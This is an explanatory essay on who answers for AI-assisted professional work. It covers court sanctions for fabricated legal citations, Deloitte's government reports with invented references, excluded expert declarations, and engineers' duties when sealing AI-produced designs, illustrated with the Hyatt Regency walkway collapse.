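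The lawyer in *Flycatcher* failed at the same question nearly three years later. Of the 60 cases in his brief, 14 were invented. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) reports that a co-defendant's lawyer found false citations and asked him to correct them. When the judge demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation, and while that matter was pending he filed a proposed reply brief with another nonexistent case. The judge entered default judgment, so his client lost the case because of his conduct. In October 2026 she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported him, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

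In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), two Tennessee lawyers filed appeal briefs with more than 24 fake citations. They also cited real cases that lacked the quoted language or didn't support the point. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit asked who had written the briefs, whether anyone had used generative AI and how anyone had checked the citations. The lawyers said the answers were privileged. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, the court disagreed but never learned whether AI was involved. It ordered each lawyer to pay $15,000 and made them pay the other side's legal fees and twice its costs. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that the fees exceeded $30,000 and that the judges had to verify every citation themselves.

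The errors in the lawyer's brief in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc.* were mostly false quotations from real cases, according to the opinion by the Fifth Circuit's chief judge (Elrod, 2026). The brief appealed sanctions for inadequate investigation, and many of its invented quotations were about when courts may impose sanctions. The court listed 16 false quotations and five other serious misstatements. In one, the lawyer cited a decision as having reversed a sanctions award when it had affirmed one. In another, she wrote that nobody had served a Rule 11 motion, although the other side had. No case-law database would have exposed that error, because it concerned the record of her own case.

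In her answers, she first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and didn't mention AI. The judges checked the case summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the false quotations. When they asked her directly, she admitted using AI but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. They didn't believe her and fined her $2,500, adding that she would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had been candid. The sanctions she was appealing had already been vacated, so her side had won despite the brief.

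Elrod says that false quotations and false statements of law attributed to real cases are now a common form of the problem, and are harder to recognise than fake cases. If so, the errors are shifting away from the kind that a lookup can catch.

Some errors are not on the list. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, a Delaware patent case described by Choe-Groves, a lawyer used an AI system to draft a reply brief, edited it out of order and missed a one-page section. That section proposed a different reading of the patent from the one his client had been arguing for. The other side spent time answering it before both sides withdrew the material. The lawyer had disclosed the mistake quickly, and in August 2026 the judge gave him only a warning. He could have caught the error just by reading his brief from beginning to end, knowing his client's position.

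### Five signatures and no check

All five lawyers who signed the *Lexos* briefs broke Rule 11 because none of them had verified the citations. One had drafted the worst brief with ChatGPT while his mother and aunt were dying, and meant to check it later. The lead attorney, a partner at another firm, never looked at it. Another partner worked on a different filing, and an associate made a few changes, but nobody had asked him to check the citations. The local counsel, a Kansas lawyer who sponsored the out-of-state team, received the drafts on the day they were due. He read them in full but relied on the drafters because no quotation struck him as odd.

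If five people had each independently caught 70% of the errors, only about one error in 400 would have survived. In *Lexos*, the second to fifth signatures added no protection, and they may have done harm if having colleagues made the drafter feel safer. The judge released the associate from further sanctions and divided the rest among the others by role. The drafter had to pay $5,000 and lost permission to appear in the case.

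In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, an Illinois state case, partners relied on each other in the same way. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* reports that a partner with eleven years' experience used ChatGPT for part of a post-trial brief, knowing that other partners would review it. They reviewed it, but the lead counsel didn't regard checking the cases as part of his final review. After the other side exposed one invented case, he argued that it was only one of 58. His opponents then found 14 places where the cited cases did not support the brief. ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit* reports that in December 2025 the judge ordered the lead counsel, who had signed the brief, to pay $10,000 and the firm to pay $49,500.

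In *Leiske*, the signer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was piloting a tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Unlike the Illinois firm, his firm escaped punishment, because its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and it had trained more than 200 employees. The Illinois firm's policy left the review to whichever lawyer had used the AI tool. Before deciding, the Delaware judge asked who had entered the prompts, what the paralegal's instructions were, whether a lawyer had compared the text with the sources, and whether the paralegal's corrections had reached the final version. Any signer could usefully record these details in advance.

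Local counsel usually sign late and know the least about the case. Courts have varied widely in how they treat them. The Delaware federal judge mentioned in the opening section spared the local counsel while imposing $3,000 in sanctions on the others, as Keckley reported. An Oregon judge ordered one to pay 15% of $94,704.38 in costs and fees, or about $14,200, for failing to take a meaningful part in the case, according to *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (Mealey's, 2026).

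In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case, local counsel on both sides had signed briefs that cited nonexistent cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* (2026) reports that one had discussed the substance of the drafts with the out-of-state lawyer but never checked the citations. The other had earlier given permission for his signature to be used and didn't know that the motions were being filed. The judge found that the first had been careless, not dishonest, but still sanctioned her. All four lawyers were punished, and the penalties included two-year bans from entering appearances in that court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Sanctioned Over AI Use on Both Sides in Federal Case* (2026).

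England's High Court ruled on two such failures in June 2025, in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* and a case heard alongside it. In *Ayinde*, a junior barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. She denied relying on AI, but the judges rejected her explanation. In the other case, a solicitor had used his client's AI-assisted legal research without checking it, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It held that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers that publishing guidance was not enough and that they must take practical steps to make sure lawyers followed it.

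### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods in court. It held 979 cases from around the world when its newest entry was dated 26 January 2026. Of the 50 newest entries, 30 concerned people representing themselves, 18 concerned lawyers, one concerned a prosecutor and one concerned a judge. On 18 February the Fifth Circuit counted 239 cases in the database involving lawyers in the United States.

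These figures don't measure how often lawyers file unchecked AI work. Charlotin includes a case only if a court or tribunal discussed the AI use more than in passing, and normally only if it found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. A case won't appear if the opponent and the judge both missed the false citation, or if the parties settled before the court discussed it. Many entries list the AI use as only implied. The database also doesn't count the briefs that lawyers drafted with AI and checked properly, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. A rising count could reflect more carelessness, more AI use or more suspicious opponents, and all three seem likely.

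### Should courts ask for another certificate?

In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. The Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from his court, then proposed a similar rule for its own cases. Many of the thirteen comments it received argued that existing rules already required lawyers to submit accurate information. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead. In *Fletcher*, Elrod wrote both that the problem was getting worse and that the existing rules were "well equipped" to handle it. Both can be true if the rules are good at punishing the conduct but not at preventing it.

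Other courts have required more specific assurances, often from people who have already misused AI. After the false quotations in *An v. Archblock*, Will ordered the litigant responsible to include a sworn statement with any later AI-assisted filing. The statement had to name the tool, identify the passages the tool had produced, and confirm that a person had checked that each citation was accurate and supported the point. A federal judge in Georgia required a lawyer to swear, with every document he filed, that he had personally checked all the citations and quotations. In Florida, a federal judge held in *ByoPlanet v. Johansson* (2025) that lawyers must ensure that AI-generated propositions and authorities are trustworthy, a duty that exists with or without a certificate.

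Having to sign a certificate just before filing reminds the lawyer to check the cases while there is still time. A lawyer who has sworn to reading each case also can't later say that a paralegal was supposed to do it. Self-represented litigants, who may never have heard of Rule 11, would learn from the certificate what the court expects.

However, disclosing AI use doesn't show that anyone verified the output, and AI and ordinary research are becoming harder to tell apart. Two of the legal research services that the lawyer in *Fletcher* named turned out to be generative AI products. If every filing needs a disclosure, judges will learn little from it. Lawyers can also sign certificates without reading them. The New York lawyer who swore that she had followed a careful manual process had in effect supplied a false certificate.

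Rule 11 itself could require signers to certify that they have read every cited authority. This would settle whether a partner may rely on an associate's reading. It would also mean that partners spend much more time before signing, or that their certifications are untrue more often. The drafters once dropped the express certification that the signer had read the filing, and they could object that the existing duties already cover the authorities.

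A federal court in Montana ordered a self-represented litigant who had cited invented cases to file paper copies of the source for every authority he cited, according to Charlotin's database. This is a better remedy because he can't print a case that doesn't exist and the judge doesn't have to search for the real ones, though the copies don't prove that he read them. Requiring links or copies from everyone would add little work for honest lawyers, since they should have the decisions open anyway.

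### Do sanctions deter?

There is no good measurement of whether sanctions deter lawyers from filing unchecked AI work. A proper test would compare lawyers who faced different penalties but used AI equally often, and nobody has figures on how often they use it. The individual cases are discouraging. The lawyer in *Fletcher* had been before another Texas judge in 2025, who found that she had acted recklessly but imposed no fine, trusting that she had learned her lesson. Her firm had promised him that it was reinforcing its standards. The Illinois partner who used ChatGPT had already been sanctioned elsewhere for a motion with at least 12 invalid citations, and had published on the dangers of unverified AI. But these are lawyers whom sanctions failed to deter, and databases don't record those who read about *Mata* and started checking their citations.

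Small fines probably do little by themselves to make lawyers check their filings. If checking a brief properly takes five hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour, it costs $2,000, so a $2,500 fine alone makes checking worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is above 80%. Most of the deterrent must come from embarrassment, disciplinary referrals and lost clients. A fine deters even less if the lawyer's firm or malpractice insurer pays it. In *Leiske*, the court made the partner pay personally.

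In an Alabama case, *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the judge concluded that fines and public embarrassment were not working and disqualified the lawyers from the case. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit was more lenient in 2026. It reprimanded but did not fine a lawyer whose brief contained AI-written summaries of eight agency decisions, one of which didn't exist. One of the three judges dissented and wanted a financial penalty, according to Legal Newsline's *Pennsylvania lawyer dodges fine despite AI blunder*. The majority wrote that because the lawyer had signed the brief as an officer of the court, it had at first assumed his efforts were earnest but mistaken.

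Judges also punish evasion more heavily than the original failure to check. The Illinois judge said the most serious part of the case was the lawyers' conduct after they had had time to discover the errors, and the Delaware lawyer who owned up quickly paid nothing. This gives lawyers a stronger reason to confess than to check, because a lawyer who expects to apologise promptly may decide that the risk of signing an unread citation is acceptable.

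## Putting a name to reports and expert declarations

Consultants who write reports for governments have no equivalent of Rule 11. A minister may rely on a consultant's report as heavily as a judge relies on a brief, but the name on the cover is usually the firm's. When a government writes a report itself, the name is often an office's or a commission's. Expert witnesses sign personally, as lawyers do.

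| Document | Who attests | To whom | What the reader can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy report | The firm | The client that commissioned it | The client can enforce the contract, including any terms on quality and payment. The public usually can't enforce anything |
| Expert declaration | The expert, by name and under penalty of perjury | The court | The judge can exclude it, and a knowing lie is a crime |
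| Government report | The office or commission that issues it | The public, and often whoever ordered the report | Very little, beyond political pressure for a correction |

Perjury law punishes only knowing falsehoods, so a careless expert faces little risk of conviction. The practical risk is that the judge will refuse to consider the expert's evidence.

### Deloitte's report for Australia

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, to review the rules and software that penalise people who don't meet the conditions of their unemployment benefits. Deloitte had to compare the code with the law, so its report was close to an audit of whether the department was acting legally. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

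The department agreed that Deloitte could analyse the code with a tool based on ChatGPT. In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte said its staff had also used AI for two small jobs just before publication. They pasted in a summary of a court case and asked for a shorter one, and they pasted in a list of sources with some draft citations for the tools to complete and format. According to Deloitte, its review of the AI output corrected some errors but not all of them.

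The client's staff looked at the footnotes too. Records from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that three days before the final report an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems, mostly broken links, three of which led to missing pages. Nobody seems to have asked whether the works in the footnotes existed.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in the Deloitte report and alerted the press. In The Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, he says he knew instantly that something was wrong when he saw a book attributed to a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, with a title outside her field.

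On 22 August 2025, the day the first press questions arrived, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. Five days later a journalist pointed out that Deloitte had also invented a quotation from a federal judge and attributed it to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs. Rudge thought this more serious than the invented books because it misstated the law to a government that was relying on the report.

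The department then checked the references line by line and could not find many of them. This check was imperfect, since the department's list places the same article by Terry Carney, a welfare law scholar, in two different journals, and the checker marked both entries as accurate.

In September a senior official at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations complained to Deloitte that it had told the finance department, but not hers, that AI had caused the errors. Her letter, which the department released, also demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract's value. Deloitte repaid it. In October Deloitte's chief executive apologised in a letter (Deloitte, 2025) and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This is hard to reconcile with its earlier letter, in which Deloitte said it had reviewed AI output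 in line with its policies.

Deloitte also added a disclosure of AI use to the corrected report. The firm said this disclosure covered the code-analysis tool that the department had approved. Different tools had garbled the citations.

### Deloitte's plan for Newfoundland and Labrador

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte about C$1.6 million for a 526-page plan to staff its health service. In *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025), the province put its own name to the plan, presenting it as government policy with more than 100 recommendations.

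Six months later, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations of papers that did not appear to exist. Deloitte had cited one of them for the claim that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting and training new ones. Martha MacLeod, a supposed co-author, told the news site that her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one. Another supposed author said she had worked with only three of her six listed co-authors.

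Deloitte replied through a spokesperson who did not give a name. The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* quotes the spokesperson as saying that the firm was "fully responsible" for its work, had used AI only to support a few citations, and stood by its recommendations.

A resident, Chris Bruce, complained to the province's accounting regulator, which at first decided to investigate but concluded in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction. Brake (2026) explains in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* that the province had signed its contract with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company, not Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm that the regulator oversees. No accountant under the regulator's authority had worked on the plan. Yet the report bore only the name "Deloitte". Bruce argues that the consultants borrowed the accountants' reputation. He seems to be right,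 because a reader would reasonably take the brand to mean that the accountants' professional rules applied.

Losing future contracts would hurt a consulting firm more than a partial refund, but there is little sign that Deloitte has lost any in this case. NTV's *Provincial government releases core staffing review* reports that the province has since published another Deloitte staffing review, though the province had selected the firm before the false citations came to light.

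### Expert declarations

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Minnesota was defending a law against political deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of people. Its attorney general, Keith Ellison, submitted a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who charged $600 an hour. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. According to the law firm Dechert (2024), Hancock had given the AI model GPT-4o bullet points to turn into paragraphs, leaving the word "cite" in brackets to remind himself to add sources, and the model apparently treated the word as an instruction.

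The plaintiffs found the false references. Ellison's office contacted Hancock only after reading their motion to exclude his evidence, according to the court's order. Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge scolds state over AI errors in 'deepfakes' lawsuit* (2025) reports that Hancock admitted the errors but stood by his substantive claims.

Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the whole declaration in January 2025. She refused to accept a corrected version because she no longer found Hancock credible, though she did not dispute his qualifications. She accepted that Ellison's office had not known about the fake citations. But The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorneys May Have to Ask Expert Witnesses "Whether They Have Used AI"* (2025) quotes her warning that lawyers may now have to ask their experts whether they used AI and how they verified the results.

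Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), a law firm's survey of similar cases, likewise tells lawyers to review expert reports carefully before submitting them. This assumes that the expert introduces the errors and the lawyer can catch them, but in a 2026 federal case in Washington State, the lawyer introduced them. The plaintiff's lawyer eventually conceded that she had helped prepare the expert reports, and that two AI tools she claimed not to understand had generated the false citations. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) adds that the experts apparently hadn't verified them. The judge excluded one expert's report, finding that the citations made the expert's opinions inherently unreliable. The expert had signed a lawyer's unchecked work, much as the New York lawyer had let someone else use his filing credentials.

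### Reports that governments issue themselves

In May 2025 a US commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist. One was a paper on teenage anxiety whose listed lead author, the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, said she had not written it. The *Washington Post* then found that some of the reference links contained a marker left by OpenAI's software.

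The White House press secretary blamed formatting and referred questions about AI to the health department. The government replaced the report with a corrected version, and the health department said the substance had not changed. We know less about how these errors arose than about Deloitte's or Hancock's, because there was no client owed a refund and no judge to question the drafters.

Newfoundland's ten-year education plan, the Education Accord, also contained false references. Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, who led the work, said the errors had probably been introduced within the government after they handed over their draft. The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* (2026) reports that the education department then promised to verify AI use within government, which seemed to support their account. If they were right, their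 names were on changes they had never seen. A named author can fairly answer for a report only if nobody changes it after the author's final approval.

### When the findings can stand

Deloitte in both countries, Hancock and the US health department all defended their work by saying that the references were wrong but the findings were right. This can be true. Whether the Australian software follows the law depends on the code and the legislation, so an invented book on administrative justice doesn't change the answer. Newfoundland's health department says the lasting value of its plan is a model that forecasts staffing needs, and that the false citations did not affect the model. Sometimes the source is real, as when the Australian report cited a genuine article by Carney under the wrong title.

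The defence is much weaker where the citation was the claim's only support. Retention payments may well save Newfoundland money, but a reader who relied on the paper attributed to MacLeod had no evidence that they do. The claim remains unsupported until someone finds a real study or does the calculation.

Deloitte's first attempt to correct its Australian report illustrates the difficulty. The report had cited one invented book six times, always with page numbers. Deloitte replaced all six citations with the same real book chapter, without page numbers. It replaced an invented article about social security with a real one about the structure of the Australian information commissioner's office. The replacements may be somewhat relevant, but consultants who look for a source after writing the conclusion will tend to pick one that agrees with it.

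Readers take a footnote to mean that the writer opened the source and found something there, which is impossible if the source is a book that does not exist. Under Deloitte's explanation, its staff may have read real sources and the AI tool then corrupted accurate citations. This fits the Carney article, but it is less convincing for the invented book, because a team that had read the real chapter should have been able to say which pages it meant. The source list and draft citations that Deloitte's staff gave the tool would settle the question, but Deloitte did not include them in the letters that the two departments released.

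Even a corrected citation may not support the claim. Deloitte had cited Carney's article to justify building the benefits software in separate modules, but a critic pointed out that Carney argues against overly restrictive conditions on benefits. Deloitte called this criticism misguided, saying that Carney objects to rigid systems and that its own proposal would make the software more flexible. The article was real, but correcting its title could not show who was right.

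False references are strong evidence that nobody properly checked the final text, and weaker evidence about work done separately, such as the code analysis. But most readers cannot repeat the code analysis, so they have to judge its quality partly from what they can check, such as the references. Provinzino gave Hancock no credit for the parts he had got right, while the Australian department kept Deloitte's findings and took back less than a quarter of the price. The judge could decide the motion without Hancock, but the department would presumably have had to commission months of work again if it had rejected the findings.

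### What a commissioning body can demand

A client can ask for a named person who has read the final text and will answer for it. The judge could assess Hancock's credibility because he was named, whereas the Newfoundland public got an anonymous spokesperson. The named person should be senior enough to delay publication, or the firm may just put forward a junior employee. The client could also insist on a member of a regulated profession, if the regulator confirms in advance that it would have jurisdiction. Neither Australia nor Newfoundland seems to have adopted such a requirement. The Department of Finance template for Australian consulting orders has a space for the supplier's representative to sign, but they are signing the contract, not the report.

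A source file would do more to show that somebody had read the evidence. It would list each factual claim, the source and page, the passage that supports it, and who opened the source. The Australian department built part of such a file when it checked the references, but only after publication and at its own expense. A firm could also generate a source file with AI, so the client should open the sources for a random selection of entries. In a report carried by paNOW, a commentator named Shepherd recommended that governments make consultants prove they had done the research themselves. The new Australian rules go partway by requiring records of AI use, but even complete records might not show that anyone had read a source.

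Both governments now have rules for disclosing AI use. The new Australian templates let an agency refuse or consent to the use of AI. A supplier with consent must describe its planned use, use only the approved systems, check the quality of their output and keep detailed records. Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* describes similar model clauses for other government contracts. Newfoundland now makes bidders declare every intended use of AI, and it can audit that use or refuse permission. In March 2026, The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* reported that Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia had no such provisions, while Alberta expected companies to document their AI use in case of an audit.

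Disclosure would have been most useful in Australia if it had covered small jobs such as formatting footnotes, because that was where the false references came from. Even so, a client who reads that a firm will use AI to format footnotes may see no reason to worry. Rules for contractors would not have applied to the "Make America Healthy Again" report, which the government issued itself.

The Australian department could demand money back because it had tied the final payment to a report of professional quality. Newfoundland's 2023 contract had no terms about AI, and in March 2026 the province was still "reviewing options related to compensation". A better contract would set a deadline for corrections, require the firm to publish a list of them, and specify a refund for each fabricated source whether or not the findings change. The client could then get money back without proving that a finding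 was wrong. Neither government has announced a term like this.

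## Sealing an engineering design

American states generally require a licensed engineer to put a personal seal on a building design. The seal is a stamp with the engineer's name and licence number, and it makes that engineer answerable for the design even if other people, or software, produced most of it. A consultancy, by contrast, can issue a report without making clear which of its staff will answer for it.

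### Responsible charge

An engineer who seals a design certifies that they had responsible charge of it. NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, defines responsible charge in its model law as direct control and personal supervision of the engineering work. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers, adds that the engineer must take part from conception to completion, so looking over drawings that others have finished is not enough.

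Each state sets its own binding definition. North Carolina's rule, as Justia reproduces it, requires the engineer to have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, with authority to change or reject it while it is in progress. According to training slides from NCDOT, the state's transportation department, the engineer must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions and must keep the calculations and drawings. If anyone doubts that the engineer was in charge, the engineer has to prove it.

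Professional bodies differ on whether a late review can ever be enough. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2005) told a caller to its ethics hotline that its code allowed an engineer to seal plans prepared by someone else after reviewing them, but that state rules might not. This is close to NSPE's position only if reviewing means making each important decision again, rather than just reading the drawings.

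### Too many plans to review

Engineers were sealing more than they could check long before AI. NSPE's *Signing and Sealing Plans Not Prepared by Engineer* (Board of Ethical Review Case 86-2) concerns the chief engineer of a large firm. He helped set the concept and requirements for each design and answered technical questions, but the firm had so many projects that he found it impossible to check the designs in detail. He sealed some of them anyway because he trusted the people he had hired. The Board concluded that it was unethical for him to seal plans that he had neither prepared nor checked and reviewed in detail. It pointed to a rule under which only the engineers who prepared each part of a design seal that part.

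Many engineers objected that firms did not work this way. In Case 90-6, four years later, the NSPE Board agreed that its code should not set an impossible standard, and said that a review "in some detail" would have been enough. The Board called this a clarification, but it looks more like a loosening of the standard. It is also an awkward precedent, because if firms get used to sealing AI-produced designs after a quick look, the same reasoning would let the Board lower its ethical standard to match.

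Between those two opinions, a Missouri court took a much harder line on what engineers customarily do.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981 two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The second-floor walkway had hung directly below the fourth-floor one. The original design suspended both from the same six steel rods, which ran from the roof through the crossbeams of the fourth-floor walkway to those of the second-floor walkway. A nut under each beam held it up. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones, one from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and the other from the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam.

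The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) gives the figures needed to calculate the effect in a few lines of arithmetic. A typical span of walkway had a design weight of about 16,500 pounds, and the building code required an allowance of 24,100 pounds for people, for a total of 40,600 pounds. Each crossbeam carried half of the span on either side, so its load was also 40,600 pounds. It had a rod at each end, so each connection between beam and rod had to carry 20,300 pounds.

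With one continuous rod, this was true on both floors. With two rods, the second-floor walkway hung from the fourth-floor beam, so the connection there had to carry 20,300 pounds from each walkway. Two people can hang from one rope if each grips it. If the lower one holds the other's ankles instead, the rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's hands carry twice as much.

| Pounds, approximately | One continuous rod | Two rods, as built |
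|---|---|---|
| Load in the rod from the roof | 40,600 | 40,600 |
| Load on the second-floor connection | 20,300 | 20,300 |
| Load on the fourth-floor connection | 20,300 | 40,600 |
| Strength expected of the fourth-floor connection under the code | 33,900 | 68,000 |
| Its estimated actual strength | 20,500 | 18,600 |

The strength implied by the code includes a safety factor of 1.67. The original connection was already too weak, with about 60% of that strength, though the investigators concluded that it would have held the crowd that evening. The altered connection had barely a quarter of the implied strength and could support little more than the walkways' own weight.

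Jack Gillum, president of the engineering firm G.C.E., sealed the structural drawings, and his employee Daniel Duncan ran the project. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1988) describes how a change from one rod to two passed G.C.E.'s review. The structural drawings led the fabricator to believe that G.C.E. had already designed the connections, while Duncan expected the fabricator to design them. The fabricator then sent G.C.E. its shop drawings, the detailed drawings for making the steelwork, which showed two rods. A G.C.E. technician checked the sizes and materials, noticed the change and asked about it, and Duncan told him that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept."

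Neither engineer reviewed the altered connection. According to Structure magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, the firm's policy required more than a technician's check on connections whose failure alone could bring down the whole structure. The shop drawings nevertheless carried review stamps from the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect. The court said Gillum's seal was on the structural drawings, but Missouri law made the owner of a seal responsible for the whole engineering project unless he disclaimed part of it in writing, which Gillum had not done.

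The engineers had a second chance during construction, when the atrium roof collapsed for an unrelated reason and the owner paid G.C.E. to check the entire atrium's design. Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel personally. The firm reported that the walkways were satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

Missouri's licensing board revoked both engineers' licences and the firm's certificate, and the appeals court upheld this in 1988. Gillum had relied on his project engineer and design team, according to ASCE (2007), much as the chief engineer in Case 86-2 relied on his staff. Both men also argued that engineers customarily left such connections to fabricators. The court replied that custom could not override the licensing law and that an engineer cannot delegate responsibility for a sealed project. It added that the board could have disciplined them even if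 the walkways had never fallen.

The technician compared the new drawing with the old one, but that could not have shown whether the change was safe. The nuts and washers were the same, and so were most of the loads. An engineer had to trace again, link by link, how the weight of each walkway reached the roof to find the connection that now carried twice the load. The same problem arises when someone asks an AI tool to revise a detail. Software can highlight every line that changed, but the part in danger may look exactly as it did before.

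### What the rules say about AI

The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics board considered AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer whose mentor had retired used AI software to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant, and an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to produce plans for changes at the site. The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but reviewed the plans only "at a high level." The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

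The Board accepted that the report had stayed under the engineer's control, much as if an intern had drafted it, but it faulted the engineer for entering the client's information into the AI software without permission and for not citing technical sources. It was more critical of the plans. Although it did not consider using the drafting tool unethical in itself, it found that the engineer had acted unethically by sealing the tool's output without having been in responsible charge.

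The opinion is inconsistent about disclosure. The Board says in its discussion that the AI contribution warranted telling the client, but concludes that the engineer had no duty to do so unless the contract required it. The Board also quotes NSPE's position that reviewing finished work is not enough, yet it accepts a report that software wrote and the engineer mostly just reviewed. Perhaps it did so because the engineer had been observing the site for more than a year and could judge at least part of the draft from independent knowledge.

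The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* in July 2025. Under these, engineers may give an AI tool only data that a licensee has verified. They must also be able to reproduce its output "independently from any AI program." NCEES's Position Statement 6.10, adopted the same year, calls for independent checks and clear documentation of methods, data and assumptions. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent that statement to the state's engineers in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), with a covering letter explaining that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule.

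| Document | Does it bind? | Main demand on the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| NSPE Case 24-2 | No, it is an advisory ethics opinion | Stay in responsible charge of the tool and its output |
| NCEES Position Statement 6.10 | Not unless a state adopts it | Check AI results independently and document the basis for them |
| North Carolina's AI guidelines | They are guidance on a binding rule, though partly worded as commands | Verify the inputs and be able to reproduce the output |
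| North Carolina's conduct rule | Yes, it binds every licensed engineer in the state | Have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it |

The conduct rule published by the North Carolina Office of Administrative Hearings does not seem to mention reproducing anything, so it is unclear whether the board could discipline an engineer solely for failing the reproducibility test. But an engineer who could neither reproduce nor explain a design would have trouble claiming full knowledge of it.

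### From an AI draft to a seal

None of these documents sets out an order of work, but the order below is consistent with all of them. It starts before the AI tool runs because responsible charge also starts then.

1. Fix the inputs. Write down the loads, ground conditions, materials and code requirements, and confirm each against its source before giving it to the tool. If one of them changes later, start again from here.

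2. Make an independent estimate of the few quantities that decide whether the design is safe, preferably before looking at the tool's answer. The Hyatt calculation above is about the right level of effort. If the design and the estimate disagree, the explanation has to account for the size of the difference, as it did for the auditor comparing interest expense.

3. Check the governing load cases and the interfaces. A governing load case is the combination of loads that brings a part closest to failure. For a light canopy, it may be wind lifting the roof, and a tool that has checked fifty combinations of snow and people may have left it out. Then follow the loads across every boundary between parts that different people or programs designed. A review published by the State of Minnesota describes a project on which the engineer for the precast concrete had accepted responsibility for the components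 only, and nobody licensed was in charge of the overall structure.

4. Record the decisions, including the reason for each important choice, the calculation behind it and who made it. Duncan testified that he had made one of the necessary strength calculations, but his firm's files did not contain it, and the court inferred that he had not done the work needed to approve the change.

5. Seal the design or refuse. In Case 20-02, a public agency made all the design decisions for repairs to its underground pipes, hired a firm to draw them up, and then asked the firm's engineer for a seal. The agency had not supplied its data on the condition of the pipes. The NSPE Board held that sealing the drawings would be unethical. A client who sends over a finished AI design and wants it stamped puts an engineer in much the same position. The engineer can ask for the data and take the decisions afresh,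 or decline. North Carolina also lets several engineers seal one document if each notes which subject the seal covers.

### Must the engineer be able to reproduce the output?

North Carolina's reproducibility test requires independence from AI programs but allows engineers to use other software. An engineer can enter an AI-produced frame into conventional analysis software and see whether the forces agree. A stricter reading that required engineers to rework the design by hand would rule out most tall buildings, since engineers have long used software to solve the thousands of equations involved.

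The word "reproducing" is harder to apply when the tool has chosen the design. Two competent engineers will lay out different frames for the same site, and neither could be expected to reproduce the other's. The sensible reading is that the engineer must be able to show, by a method that does not depend on AI, that the chosen frame meets the requirements. If the tool reports that the frame is the lightest of a million possible ones, the engineer can confirm that it is strong enough without confirming that it is the lightest, and shouldn't vouch for the latter.

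Even on this reading, some designs would fail the test. Suppose a model trained on past projects predicts how far a building will sink into unusual soil, and no conventional method gives a usable answer. An engineer could not seal a foundation that depended on the prediction. Physical testing might provide the missing check. The National Bureau of Standards determined the strength of the Hyatt connections largely by building copies and loading them. The guidelines don't mention this option, but it would be strange if they excluded it.

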